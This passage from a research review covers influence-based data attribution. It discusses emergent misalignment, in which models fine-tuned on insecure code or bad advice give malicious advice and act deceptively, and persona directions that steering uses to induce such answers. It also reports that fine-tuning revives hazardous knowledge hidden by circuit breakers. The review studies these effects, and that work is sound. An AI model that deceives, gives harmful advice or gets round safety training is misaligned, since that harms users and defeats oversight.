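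Other passages seem to help the model guess. For the statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about Alemayehu Mariam, a Californian professor. A model that associates the first name with Ethiopia could get the answer right without training on any text about Shumye. Sindlinger and colleagues' second model similarly kept many facts without the sentences that state them. Some results were noise. For example, the top passage for Cadillac's origin in Detroit advertised a podcast about comics and an Adam Sandler film.

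The two kinds of text overlapped more in larger models and with longer training, so Sindlinger and colleagues' much smaller models may show a larger mismatch than bigger models would.

### Reasoning draws on different documents from recall

An answer's text differs more from its influential documents when the task is reasoning. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked 5 million pretraining documents by influence for two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model they used 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as calculating the slope of a line between two points.

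For the 7-billion-parameter model, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%. The sample did contain answers to some of the reasoning steps. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found documents that contained the answers to single steps but ranked below the top 500.

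High-ranking documents for the reasoning questions often demonstrated a method instead. Code or mathematics for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, whereas scores for different factual questions were mostly uncorrelated. Control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly showed no such correlation, so shared wording is unlikely to explain the correlation among slope questions.

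This is good evidence that the models generalise across problems of one type, but weaker evidence about where the ability came from. Ruis and colleagues tested removal only on fine-tuning data, where retraining without the high-scoring data lowered accuracy more than retraining without randomly chosen data. They computed document gradients at the base model and answer gradients at the fine-tuned one, and assumed that any change in the base model carries over in full to the fine-tuned model. Their sample also covered only part of the pretraining data, so rarer documents outside it that contain the answers might have ranked higher. They consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

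### Grammar learned from related constructions

A model can also learn a rule without seeing an example of it. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which a singular article precedes a plural noun. They removed all 2,448 examples they could detect from a corpus of 100 million words and trained new models. To pass a test item, a model had to prefer the correct phrase to four corrupted versions. Accuracy fell from about 70% to 47%, still well above the 6.25% expected by chance.

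They then removed possible sources of this remaining knowledge. Without phrases like "a few days" or "six months is a long time", in which a plural quantity behaves like a singular noun, the model assigned a lower probability to the unseen construction. Removing a larger amount of text at random had a smaller effect. The related phrases mattered much less when the original examples were still in the corpus. Whether "a few days" counts as a source therefore depends on what else is in the corpus, as with the redundant pretraining sets in the two-parameter model.

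*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), a thesis applying the same method to a range of constructions, also found that filtering had little effect on grammatical judgements. But in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) added invented words to the training text and found that models learned how to use them from direct examples but not from indirect ones. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore ask whether filtered models generalise or only rely on word combinations that the filter left behind. For "a beautiful five days", simple models of two- or four-word sequences scored 0%, so local word combinations alone don't seem to be enough.

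### Errors in the score or a different question

If the high-ranking text isn't the withheld text, the score may be wrong. Or it may correctly show which data would change the prediction now, even though the model learned the fact or rule from other data.

The estimates clearly contain some error. TrackStar and K-FAC both correct for curvature, yet on question-word order one recovered 15% and the other 50%, for the same model and test items. The date-line fragments and the podcast also look like errors. Better estimates would probably bring the rankings closer to the withheld text, at least for grammar.

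For facts, the second explanation accounts for more of the mismatch. The tail-patch results show that text can state a fact without changing the model's answer much, and even a perfect score would reflect that difference. Misra and Mahowald's retraining supports the same explanation for grammar, because it shows that text without a construction can help a model learn it. A high score for "The boy hurt his knee" could therefore be correct, and the sentence could even be part of the rule's origin. The model needed the withheld text to get Sindlinger and colleagues' test items right, but it may have needed such sentences too. Retraining without the high-ranking sentences that lack the property would help to settle this. If the new model still learned the rule, those sentences had influence at the finished checkpoint but were not necessary for learning it.

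Agreement between the scores and the withheld text can also mislead. With only 68 million training tokens, the model trained without reflexive pronouns was slightly more accurate on the reflexive test than the full model (61.7% against 58.1%), so there is no sign that the withheld sentences had taught the rule at that size. Yet the scores recovered those sentences more often at that size than for the largest model, where withholding them lowered accuracy by 25 points.

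## Ranking the bad advice that makes a fine-tuned model broadly misaligned

For grammar rules and facts, researchers had to withhold text to learn which sentences a model needed. In emergent misalignment, where a model becomes broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, they know from the start which dataset caused the change. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Betley's team fine-tuned models to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on subjects unrelated to programming. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for harmless educational purposes.

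These controls show that the harmful examples matter as a group, but not whether they all matter equally. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to investigate this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*.

### Fine-tuning on bad advice

The experiments used three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice, about cars, careers and education. In a typical career example, a landscaper who wants to become an interior designer is told to avoid courses and spend six months watching home renovation shows. Most experiments fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B-SFT, an open model that already follows instructions, for one pass over 5,900 examples from one dataset.

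Misalignment was measured by collecting ten answers from each fine-tuned model to each of 44 questions. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values, and any grade below 3 counted as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of OLMo's answers were graded as aligned. After fine-tuning on career advice, about 45% were graded as misaligned.

The questions range from what the model would do as ruler of the world to how to put out a pan of burning oil. The model gave misaligned answers most often to safety questions like the one about burning oil, which ask for advice and so resemble the training data. The 45% therefore partly reflects bad advice spreading from careers to other subjects. But the model also gave many misaligned answers to questions about its views and wishes.

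### A score that contrasts harmful and harmless answers

The behaviour measure uses the misaligned model's own answers. Let $s_{qj}$ be the grade of answer $a_{qj}$ to question $q$, and $\bar s_q$ the average grade of the ten answers to that question. The measure is in essence

$$M(\theta)=\sum_q\sum_{j=1}^{10}(\bar s_q-s_{qj})\,\log p_\theta(a_{qj}\mid q)$$

Answers with worse grades than average get positive weights, better ones get negative weights, and the weights for each question add up to zero. If two answers to a question have grades of 1 and 7, their weights are 3 and −3. A training example that raises the log-probabilities of both answers by 0.1, perhaps because it is also advice written in English, leaves $M$ unchanged, while one that raises only the first answer's by 0.1 increases $M$ by 0.3.

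Paulo and colleagues scored every piece of advice at the misaligned model's parameters, once with EK-FAC and once with the cosine between gradients. A high score predicts that giving that piece of advice more weight in training would make this model's answers worse.

They then removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples and fine-tuned OLMo again. They tested each filter in 12 runs, combining four initialisations with three data orders. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is. The table gives the share of misaligned answers after 20% of the career advice was removed.

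| Examples removed | Ranked by influence | Ranked by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring 20% | about 40% | little change from 45% |
| Lowest-scoring 20% | almost 55% | about 47% |

Removing a random 20% barely changed the rate. Influence scores also separated the examples better than WildGuard on the other two datasets, and EK-FAC did only slightly better than the cosine. Repeating examples to make up for the missing training steps made almost no difference, so the effect does not come from shorter training.

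WildGuard classifies all the advice as unsafe, so it could rank the examples only by its confidence in that label. Paulo and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example ranks above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance.) EK-FAC reached only 0.917, yet filtering by its scores changed misalignment at least as much as filtering by WildGuard's, so how harmful an example looks is evidently different from how much it contributes to misalignment.

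It is less clear what the influential examples have in common. They tend to be more overconfident and more plainly wrong, but the correlations are moderate. Selecting data by such properties also worked less well than selecting it by influence. Some of the lowest-scoring career advice is merely unhelpful, such as recommending a free beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience.

### Small parts of the data are enough

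Removing the top 20% of examples lowers misalignment by only about 5 points because the remaining examples are still enough to cause it. When Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo on a random 5% of the data, or 295 examples, it became slightly more misaligned than with the full dataset. The misalignment rate ranged from 20% to 60% depending on which 5% they selected.

The bad advice is thus highly redundant, like the interchangeable pretraining sets added to the two-parameter model. The full dataset contains twenty separate sets of 295 examples, and a typical set is enough by itself to make the model broadly misaligned. The 5-point drop therefore doesn't measure the top examples' share of the 45%.

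Training on 1% of the data, or 59 examples, had little effect. But at 16 examples per step, that is only about four steps, and the learning rate normally takes ten to reach its maximum. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to match the usual number of steps, the top 1% produced most of the misalignment caused by the full dataset, while the bottom 1% produced hardly any.

The scores are also informative in the middle of the ranking. The researchers divided the examples into ten equal groups by score and trained a separate model on each. The model trained on the highest-scoring group had a misalignment rate about 20 points above that of a model trained on a random group, and the one trained on the lowest-scoring group was about 20 points below. The rate showed a clear overall decline from the highest-scoring group to the lowest, though it did not fall at every step.

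Part of the difference comes from how well each model learns to give bad career advice. Training on the lowest-scoring 20% reduced misalignment on career questions from about 95% to just under 80%. An example can therefore score highly because it teaches the narrow task efficiently, even if it has no special connection to harmful behaviour elsewhere.

### Why pretraining receives no credit

Fine-tuning left OLMo's existing parameters unchanged. Paulo and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix:

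$$W=W_0+c\,BA$$

Here $W_0$ holds the existing weights, $c$ is a constant, and only $A$ and $B$ change. They used a rank of 32, so the adapter for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 1.6% as many parameters as the matrix.

They computed gradients only for $A$ and $B$, so the scores treat $W_0$ as a constant. Whatever pretraining put into $W_0$, including any ability to write reckless or threatening answers, is part of the reference. They also did not score pretraining documents, and doing so with the same formula would only estimate the effect of adding those documents to the fine-tuning data.

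Every run in the retraining tests also starts from OLMo 3 7B-SFT. The tests are good evidence that the scores rank the bad advice correctly for that model, but they don't measure how much of the harmful behaviour came from pretraining.

### Teaching or eliciting misalignment

A model is unlikely to have learned what a hostile AI would do as ruler of the world from 295 pieces of bad career advice, since the advice contains nothing on the subject. The pretraining text very probably covers it. The small number of examples therefore fits the view that fine-tuning elicits harmful behaviour the model could already produce.

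But the number of examples is weak evidence by itself, because a model can learn a simple new rule from few examples, and "give confident, bad answers" is a fairly simple rule. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of OLMo's answers were aligned, but that shows what it did by default and is little evidence of what it could do. A more direct test would prompt the original model to play a reckless adviser or a hostile AI and compare its answers with those of the misaligned model. If they were similar, the case that fine-tuning elicited behaviour the model was already capable of would be much stronger.

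Paulo and colleagues also fine-tuned models of several sizes from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families. All of them became more misaligned, and in all of them removing the top 20% of examples gave a lower rate of misalignment than removing the bottom 20%. But the ranking of examples differed between models. On the automotive advice, most rank correlations between two models' scores were between 0.3 and 0.6, and some on the other datasets were negative. Scores from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation between runs does not explain the differences between models.

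For OLMo, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, filtering a model's data with another model's scores usually had a smaller effect than filtering it with the model's own scores. Scores from a model in the same family were not clearly better than scores from a model in a different family.

The effect of a piece of advice thus depends on the model trained on it. This could be because the advice elicits something that pretraining left in a different form in each model, or because it teaches something new and what a model learns from an example depends on its earlier training. The disagreement between models shows that a ranking applies to a particular combination of data and model, and it gives no reason to call certain examples the source of misalignment in general.

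The agreement between seeds is still much better than in the arithmetic experiments, where a block's score in one run was almost no help in predicting its score in another. For OLMo, a claim that a piece of advice is influential can therefore apply beyond a single fine-tuning run.

### Measuring a trait instead of an answer

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) changes the behaviour measure, one of the three choices by which Li and colleagues define an influence score. Researchers have found directions in models' internal activations that correspond to traits such as "evil". Concept Influence takes such a direction $v$ and uses $M(\theta)=v^{\top}a(x,\theta)$ in the ordinary influence formula, where $a(x,\theta)$ is the activations at one layer for a text $x$. The score predicts how much the activations would move along $v$ if $z$ were given more weight, regardless of the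 words the model then produced. The gradients and curvature still come from the fine-tuned model.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets. Half of the examples in each were harmless, and the other half were harmful opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to maths problems, depending on the dataset. They then filtered the data and trained again. For the evil trait, Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on the full insecure-code mixture gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on a small, highly ranked part of it gave a score about ten times higher.

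The comparison probably overstates Concept Influence's advantage over ordinary influence functions. The ordinary influence functions measured only the effect on the probability of the model's most evil answers, whereas Paulo and colleagues subtracted the effect on harmless ones. Scores based only on that probability also depend on incidental wording. For one answer about violent revenge that mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws, ordinary influence functions picked out training data about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence picked out data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Subtracting the effect on harmless answers might also have removed some of the irrelevant matches.

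Changing the behaviour measure reorders the examples. On three of the datasets, the scores from the two methods had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45. But the reference model stays the same, and the method also requires the direction $v$ to exist in it already, so Concept Influence can show which fine-tuning data strengthen an evil direction but not which data created it.

Kowal and colleagues also derive two cheaper scores. They first drop the inverse Hessian. By the chain rule, what remains is

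$$-v^{\top}J_xJ_z^{\top}\,\nabla_a L(z)$$

where $J_x$ and $J_z$ describe how the activations for each text respond to the parameters. They then replace $J_xJ_z^{\top}$ with the identity matrix, which leaves the push that $z$ gives the activations along $v$. Finally, they approximate that push by the difference between the activations for the training answer $y$ and those for the model's own answer $y'$ to the same prompt $p$:

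$$v^{\top}\big[a(p,y)-a(p,y')\big]$$

The derivation doesn't show that these replacements are accurate, but the resulting score, called projection difference, is faster to compute than Concept Influence. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds instead of 1,170. Leaving out the model's own answer as well reduced the time to 57 seconds.

The faster scores instead use the original model, before fine-tuning, as the reference. They measure how evil an answer appears when scored with that model, or how much more evil it appears than the model's own answer. These scores worked well for opinions and medical advice, which are close to the test questions. They were less reliable for the maths mistakes, where the fastest score sometimes failed to find the harmful examples. The faster scores also leave out curvature and much of the gradient, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference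 model.

### The same code scored before and after fine-tuning

Reddy and colleagues changed only the reference model. They used the original 6,000 insecure code examples, 6,000 closely matched secure ones, and two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code, one Qwen and one Mistral. They collected clearly misaligned answers from each model and scored every code example by the average similarity of its gradient to the gradients of those answers. To save computation, they used only the last four blocks of each network and left out the curvature.

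They computed all the scores twice, once at the misaligned model and once at the same model before fine-tuning. The table gives the AUC for separating insecure examples from secure ones.

| Model used for gradients | Source of harmful answers | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
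| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

In the first row, insecure code is strongly connected to harmful answers when scores are computed at the misaligned model. At the original Mistral model, insecure examples score slightly lower than secure ones, so those scores alone would give no reason to suspect the insecure code, although fine-tuning on it produced the misalignment. A gradient computed at the original model describes only how the model starts to change, and the connection seems to form as training proceeds.

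The high AUC at the misaligned model also may not show how the misalignment first developed. That model has already learned to write insecure code, so a training step on secure code may partly undo the fine-tuning and make harmful answers less likely. Secure examples would then get low scores, which would raise the AUC.

Reddy and colleagues did not remove insecure examples and retrain, so their experiment tests whether the scores separate two datasets, but not whether they rank examples within one. The results also vary widely between models. In the last row, the Qwen model's gradients rank secure code above insecure code about three times out of four.

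Reddy and colleagues ran a retraining test on ordinary instruction data, using gradients from a small Qwen model that had not been made misaligned. They removed the 20% of a 939,343-example dataset whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. For Qwen 3 1.7B, this lowered the success rate of one jailbreak attack, which adds optimised text to harmful requests, from 47.7% to 37.0%. The filter also helped Llama and OLMo models. An ordinary model can therefore be a useful reference for general safety, although it revealed little about emergent misalignment. They suggest that the link from code to unrelated harmful behaviour is less direct and depends more on the state of the model.

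### Rewriting an answer

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* changes the intervention: it keeps an influential example's prompt but replaces its answer. This asks what the model would have learned if the same question had been answered differently. To first order, replacing $y$ with $\tilde y$ changes the behaviour measure by

$$\frac1N\big[\mathcal I(p,\tilde y)-\mathcal I(p,y)\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples. Deleting the example gives only the second term. An example's original score therefore does not predict the effect of rewriting it, since the new answer has a gradient of its own.

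The experiments concern abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. The researchers ranked the fine-tuning data by influence on abstention, changed 2.5% of the examples and fine-tuned four models again from the same starting point. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers had much larger effects. OLMo2-7B originally abstained on 46.9% of unanswerable questions. Replacing answers with abstentions raised this to 50.2% when the examples were chosen at random, 59.7% when they had the highest scores and 63.3% when they had the lowest.

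The formula may explain why the lowest-scoring examples can be good targets for rewriting. Training on their original answers makes the model less likely to abstain, so rewriting them removes a harmful effect and adds a helpful one. But for Gemma3-4B, rewriting the highest-scoring examples worked much better.

The result was similar for refusals of dangerous requests. Deleting the highest-scoring examples lowered OLMo2-7B's score on HarmBench, which tests such refusals, only from 0.841 to 0.825. Rewriting the answers in those examples to comply lowered it to 0.416, while doing the same to random examples lowered it to 0.631. Influence scores can therefore find prompts where changing the answer would greatly affect the model's behaviour, even when deleting the example would have little effect.

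The paper did not test emergent misalignment, but the original controls make a similar comparison for whole datasets. One control changes the answers to secure code, and another changes the requests to give an educational purpose. Broad misalignment does not appear in either case. For the career advice, one could replace the answers to the 1,180 highest-scoring questions with good advice and leave the rest of the data unchanged. Misalignment would probably fall by more than the 5 points it fell after deletion, partly because training on good advice counteracts it. Rewriting 1,180 random answers in the same way would show how much of the drop comes from the good advice and how much from choosing influential questions.

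## Tracing a harmful persona back to pretraining

The influence scores for bad advice left pretraining out, but one leading explanation of emergent misalignment is mainly about pretraining. On this view, a model learns from its pretraining text to portray many kinds of character, including malicious ones, and fine-tuning on bad advice makes one of the malicious characters more active. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues proposed this explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), after studying OpenAI's GPT-4o.

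They used a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that approximates each internal activation vector $a$ as a sum of a few directions:

$$a \approx b+\sum_i f_i(a)\,d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$ is called a feature. The number $f_i(a)$ is the feature's activity, which is zero for nearly all features at any one moment. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. A persona feature is one that represents a character trait or role.

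Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder, with 2.1 million features, on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They then selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on bad advice. They tested these by steering, which means adding a multiple of $d_i$ to the activations while the model writes its answer. The feature with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Other strong features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice.

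The proposed mechanism is that a malicious or sarcastic persona makes bad advice more probable, so strengthening the persona lowers the training loss. Because the persona also affects answers on other subjects, the model becomes broadly misaligned. Rewarding bad advice in reinforcement learning also caused broad misalignment. This gives some support to the idea that the persona existed beforehand, because a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example.

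Steering the original GPT-4o shows that the direction existed before fine-tuning on bad advice, but GPT-4o had already been through pretraining and post-training. Safety training is an unlikely source, because a version without it became misaligned to a similar degree after fine-tuning on the same kind of data. The direction could still have come from the rest of post-training, and Wang and colleagues say only that the model "may" learn such personas in pretraining.

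### Steering single features in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the kind of pretraining text these features come from. They studied four open models for which other researchers had published sparse autoencoders. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 answers about medicine, law or computer security, once with subtly harmful answers and once with harmless ones. For each feature, they subtracted its average activity in the harmless version from that in the harmful version. This removes changes that come simply from training on, say, medical text.

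The test for misalignment used 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions, graded by a language model. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent. Between 17% and 35% of the harmful versions' answers were misaligned, depending on the model and subject, compared with at most 0.4% for the harmless versions.

Vetter and colleagues hand-picked 126 of the features that had risen most, choosing those whose descriptions mentioned themes such as manipulation, mockery or attempts to make a model ignore its rules. They added each feature to models that had not been trained on the harmful answers. About a fifth of the features caused misalignment. The table gives the strongest feature for each model, at the strength that produced the most misaligned answers while keeping incoherent ones to 10% or less. The last column gives the highest misalignment rate from fine-tuning on any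 of the three subjects.

| Model | Strongest feature | Misaligned after steering | Misaligned after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

Features drawn at random from the same high-ranking group almost never had this effect, so disturbing the activations in an arbitrary direction does not explain it. But the 62% does not measure the feature's share of emergent misalignment, because the researchers chose the steering strength that gave the largest effect, and that strength may push the model much further than fine-tuning does.

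The method also partly determines the conclusion that fine-tuning strengthens existing features. The list of features was fixed before the harmful fine-tuning, so the comparison can't find a direction that fine-tuning created. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest other tools for finding new features. Steering is better evidence, because it works in models without the harmful training.

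Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether fine-tuning needs such directions. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and used the differences in activations to define a small set of directions. Removing these directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the extracted directions to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

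The removal result is weaker than it looks, because the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data. The result may show only that a model unable to represent recklessness cannot learn to give reckless advice. Nadaf also started from an instruction-tuned model, so the experiment doesn't show where the directions came from.

He also measured how strongly the first step of fine-tuning, computed at the original model, pushes towards misaligned answers. Insecure code pushed about 7% harder than the same code with an educational purpose, but ordinary chat data pushed harder than either. This fits the earlier finding that insecure code does not stand out when the original model is the reference.

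In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of pretrained models, before instruction tuning, as they read the test questions. These activations predicted how well aligned the answers to those questions would be after narrow fine-tuning. Something about the uneven pattern of misalignment across questions is therefore present at the end of pretraining, but the prediction doesn't show that it is a persona.

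### Ranking a million web documents

The developers of the four models have not published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues instead used one million web documents from Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus, with equal numbers from each of 24 topics. For each of 23 features that caused misalignment, they ranked the documents by the feature's average activity in each document.

For some features, the highest-ranked texts were descriptions of fictional villains, many from fan sites. For others, they were texts about domination, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports by vigilantes who present the harm they do as self-defence. The sarcasm features responded to irony and mockery on almost any subject. Few of these texts resemble the harmful answers about medicine or law that had strengthened the features.

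The ranking uses no gradients, so it isn't an influence score. To check whether the documents affect the features at all, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the models on each feature's top 1,000 documents. The feature's activity rose in 21 of 23 cases, and in eight of those the rise was among the 200 largest across all features.

Even so, a document can activate a feature without having helped create it, just as the invented sentences about Astrobia scored high although no model had trained on them. Vetter and colleagues describe their tracing as correlational and don't know whether the models trained on any of the retrieved documents. They claim only to have found the kind of text that may have shaped the features.

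### Text that resembles the source and text that brings out the behaviour

Vetter and colleagues then tested whether training on such documents makes a model misaligned. For three of the features, they started from the 50,000 highest-ranked documents, filtered them by quality and by how misaligned they seemed, and had a language model write, for each document, a user request it could answer. They kept the 1,000 best pairs.

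They made two datasets from these pairs. For the first, a language model removed leftover web formatting but kept the human author's content and tone. For the second, it used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. They also made synthetic pairs from randomly chosen documents. The table shows the results for the two Gemma models. Every run used 1,000 pairs and the same learning rate.

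| Training data | Gemma 3 misaligned | Gemma 3 incoherent | Gemma 2 misaligned | Gemma 2 incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents | 4.6% | 32.1% | 2.3% | 73.3% |
| Synthetic pairs from those documents | 10.4% | 9.6% | 6.3% | 16.3% |
| Synthetic pairs from random documents | 4.0% | similar | 3.8% | similar |

The human-written documents mostly made the models incoherent. With half as many documents and a lower learning rate, both models stayed coherent, but fewer than 1% of their answers were misaligned. The synthetic pairs worked better, even when a different model's feature had selected the documents. At a lower learning rate, pairs based on Gemma 3's feature made 10.8% of Gemma 2's answers misaligned, more than pairs based on Gemma 2's own feature did at any setting.

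Text that resembles a plausible source of the persona did not reliably bring out the behaviour. The synthetic pairs did, although they were new and cannot have been in any model's pretraining data. Where the persona came from is therefore a separate question from what would change the model now, and an investigator who attributed the persona to the data that now strengthen the behaviour most would identify the wrong source.

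Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning ties a persona from pretraining to the assistant role, and that synthetic pairs point to the persona efficiently without adding much content. This would explain why villain stories can strengthen a feature without changing how the model answers users, since the stories show how a villain talks but don't present the assistant as one.

The failure of the human-written documents is only moderate evidence for this view. Most of them weren't written as answers to questions, and once a model has become incoherent, we can't tell whether it would otherwise have become misaligned. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of the phrasing of machine-written text. Testing human-written answers with the same content would help. Wang and colleagues had similar difficulty with human-written data, which made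 GPT-4o misaligned only when the model also became slightly incoherent.

The content of the documents does matter. Across models and learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with pairs from the selected documents as with pairs from random ones. Vetter and colleagues conclude that content accounts for most of the effect. In the table, that holds for Gemma 3, where the selected documents add 6.5 of the 10.4 points, but not for Gemma 2, where they add 2.5 of the 6.3 points.

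### Pretraining again with different text about AI

The direct test would be to add or remove such documents during pretraining, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test on text about AI, to find out whether stories and warnings about misaligned AI make models behave that way. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. One used ordinary web text, and another used the same text without most discussion of AI. The other two used text with added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and acted either badly or well.

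Each test question describes a situation and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. A language model wrote some of the questions from articles and others from textbooks. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the article questions, but not like those in the textbook questions. The table shows how often the pretrained models chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
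|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had a large effect that carried over to situations they did not cover. The evidence that text about misaligned AI does harm is weaker. On the article questions, the first and third models were close to the 50% that guessing would give, so they had little preference, and on the textbook questions the added documents made no difference. The filtered model is better evidence, because removing ordinary text about AI lowered the rate on both sets.

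Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations followed by 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included documents about aligned AI. Two-stage influence formulas are meant to estimate this kind of difference, which the experiment measured directly for a whole kind of text. Because post-training was the same, the difference must come from pretraining or from random variation between runs. There was only one pretraining run per condition, because each took about 20,000 GPU-hours, but random variation is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 percentage points.

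Post-training also reversed the apparent effect of the documents about misaligned AI. Before post-training, the model trained with these documents was slightly more misaligned than the one trained with ordinary text, but afterwards it was less misaligned, with or without the instruction. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. The same documents could therefore be scored as harmful when the pretrained model is the reference and as helpful when the post-trained model is.

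Adding documents about aligned AI throughout pretraining gave a misalignment rate of 13.2% after post-training. Adding about a tenth as many in a short extra stage at the end gave a similar rate, 15.2%. A model's expectations about how an AI assistant behaves can thus change after it has learned nearly everything else.

Tice and colleagues tested whether alignment pretraining mitigates emergent misalignment and report negative results. One possible reason is that the harmful persona doesn't depend on text about AI. Their filter removed discussion of AI and unfavourable text about other non-human minds, but human villains remained in all four corpora. The documents that Vetter and colleagues retrieved contain many human villains.

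### How much training it takes to restore an ability

Filtering can also show whether a model that seems to lack an ability has lost it or merely doesn't use it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and dangerous applications, from pretraining data. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of pretraining documents. The models again had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens.

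O'Brien and colleagues measured the missing knowledge with a public multiple-choice test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it, so they also asked the models to rate each answer without seeing the others. On this version the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general abilities stayed about the same.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering the pretraining data with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text. The two methods did about equally well on the initial tests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text over about 10,000 steps. The models trained on filtered data withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with post-training safeguards did.

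The two methods differed more clearly after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. The models with circuit breaking quickly regained their hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models gained none. Unrelated articles could hardly have taught this biology, so the models with circuit breaking must have retained it.

The amount of fine-tuning is evidence because a model that still contains the knowledge needs only to start using it again, whereas a model without it has to learn each fact. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, which describes fine-tuning as usually adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that further fine-tuning can quickly revive. But a low cost is not conclusive by itself, as the two-parameter model shows. Suppose one copy has the ability but hardly uses it ($u=2$, $v=0.1$), and another has the tendency but lacks the ability ($u=0$, $v=1$). If both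 train in small steps on both kinds of data, they reach $B=1.8$ after total step sizes of

$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}\approx 2.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{2}{0.2}\approx 2.3$$

The costs are almost equal, although training elicits the ability in the first copy and teaches it in the second. The copies differ when trained on the fine-tuning data alone, because those data affect only $v$. The first still reaches 1.8, while the second stays at zero.

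In a real network, a large body of facts takes much longer to learn than the tendency to use it, so the amount of training needed to produce a behaviour is more informative there. It is least informative for simple behaviours, which take little training either to learn or to revive.

### Elicitation as a reweighting of the base model's answers

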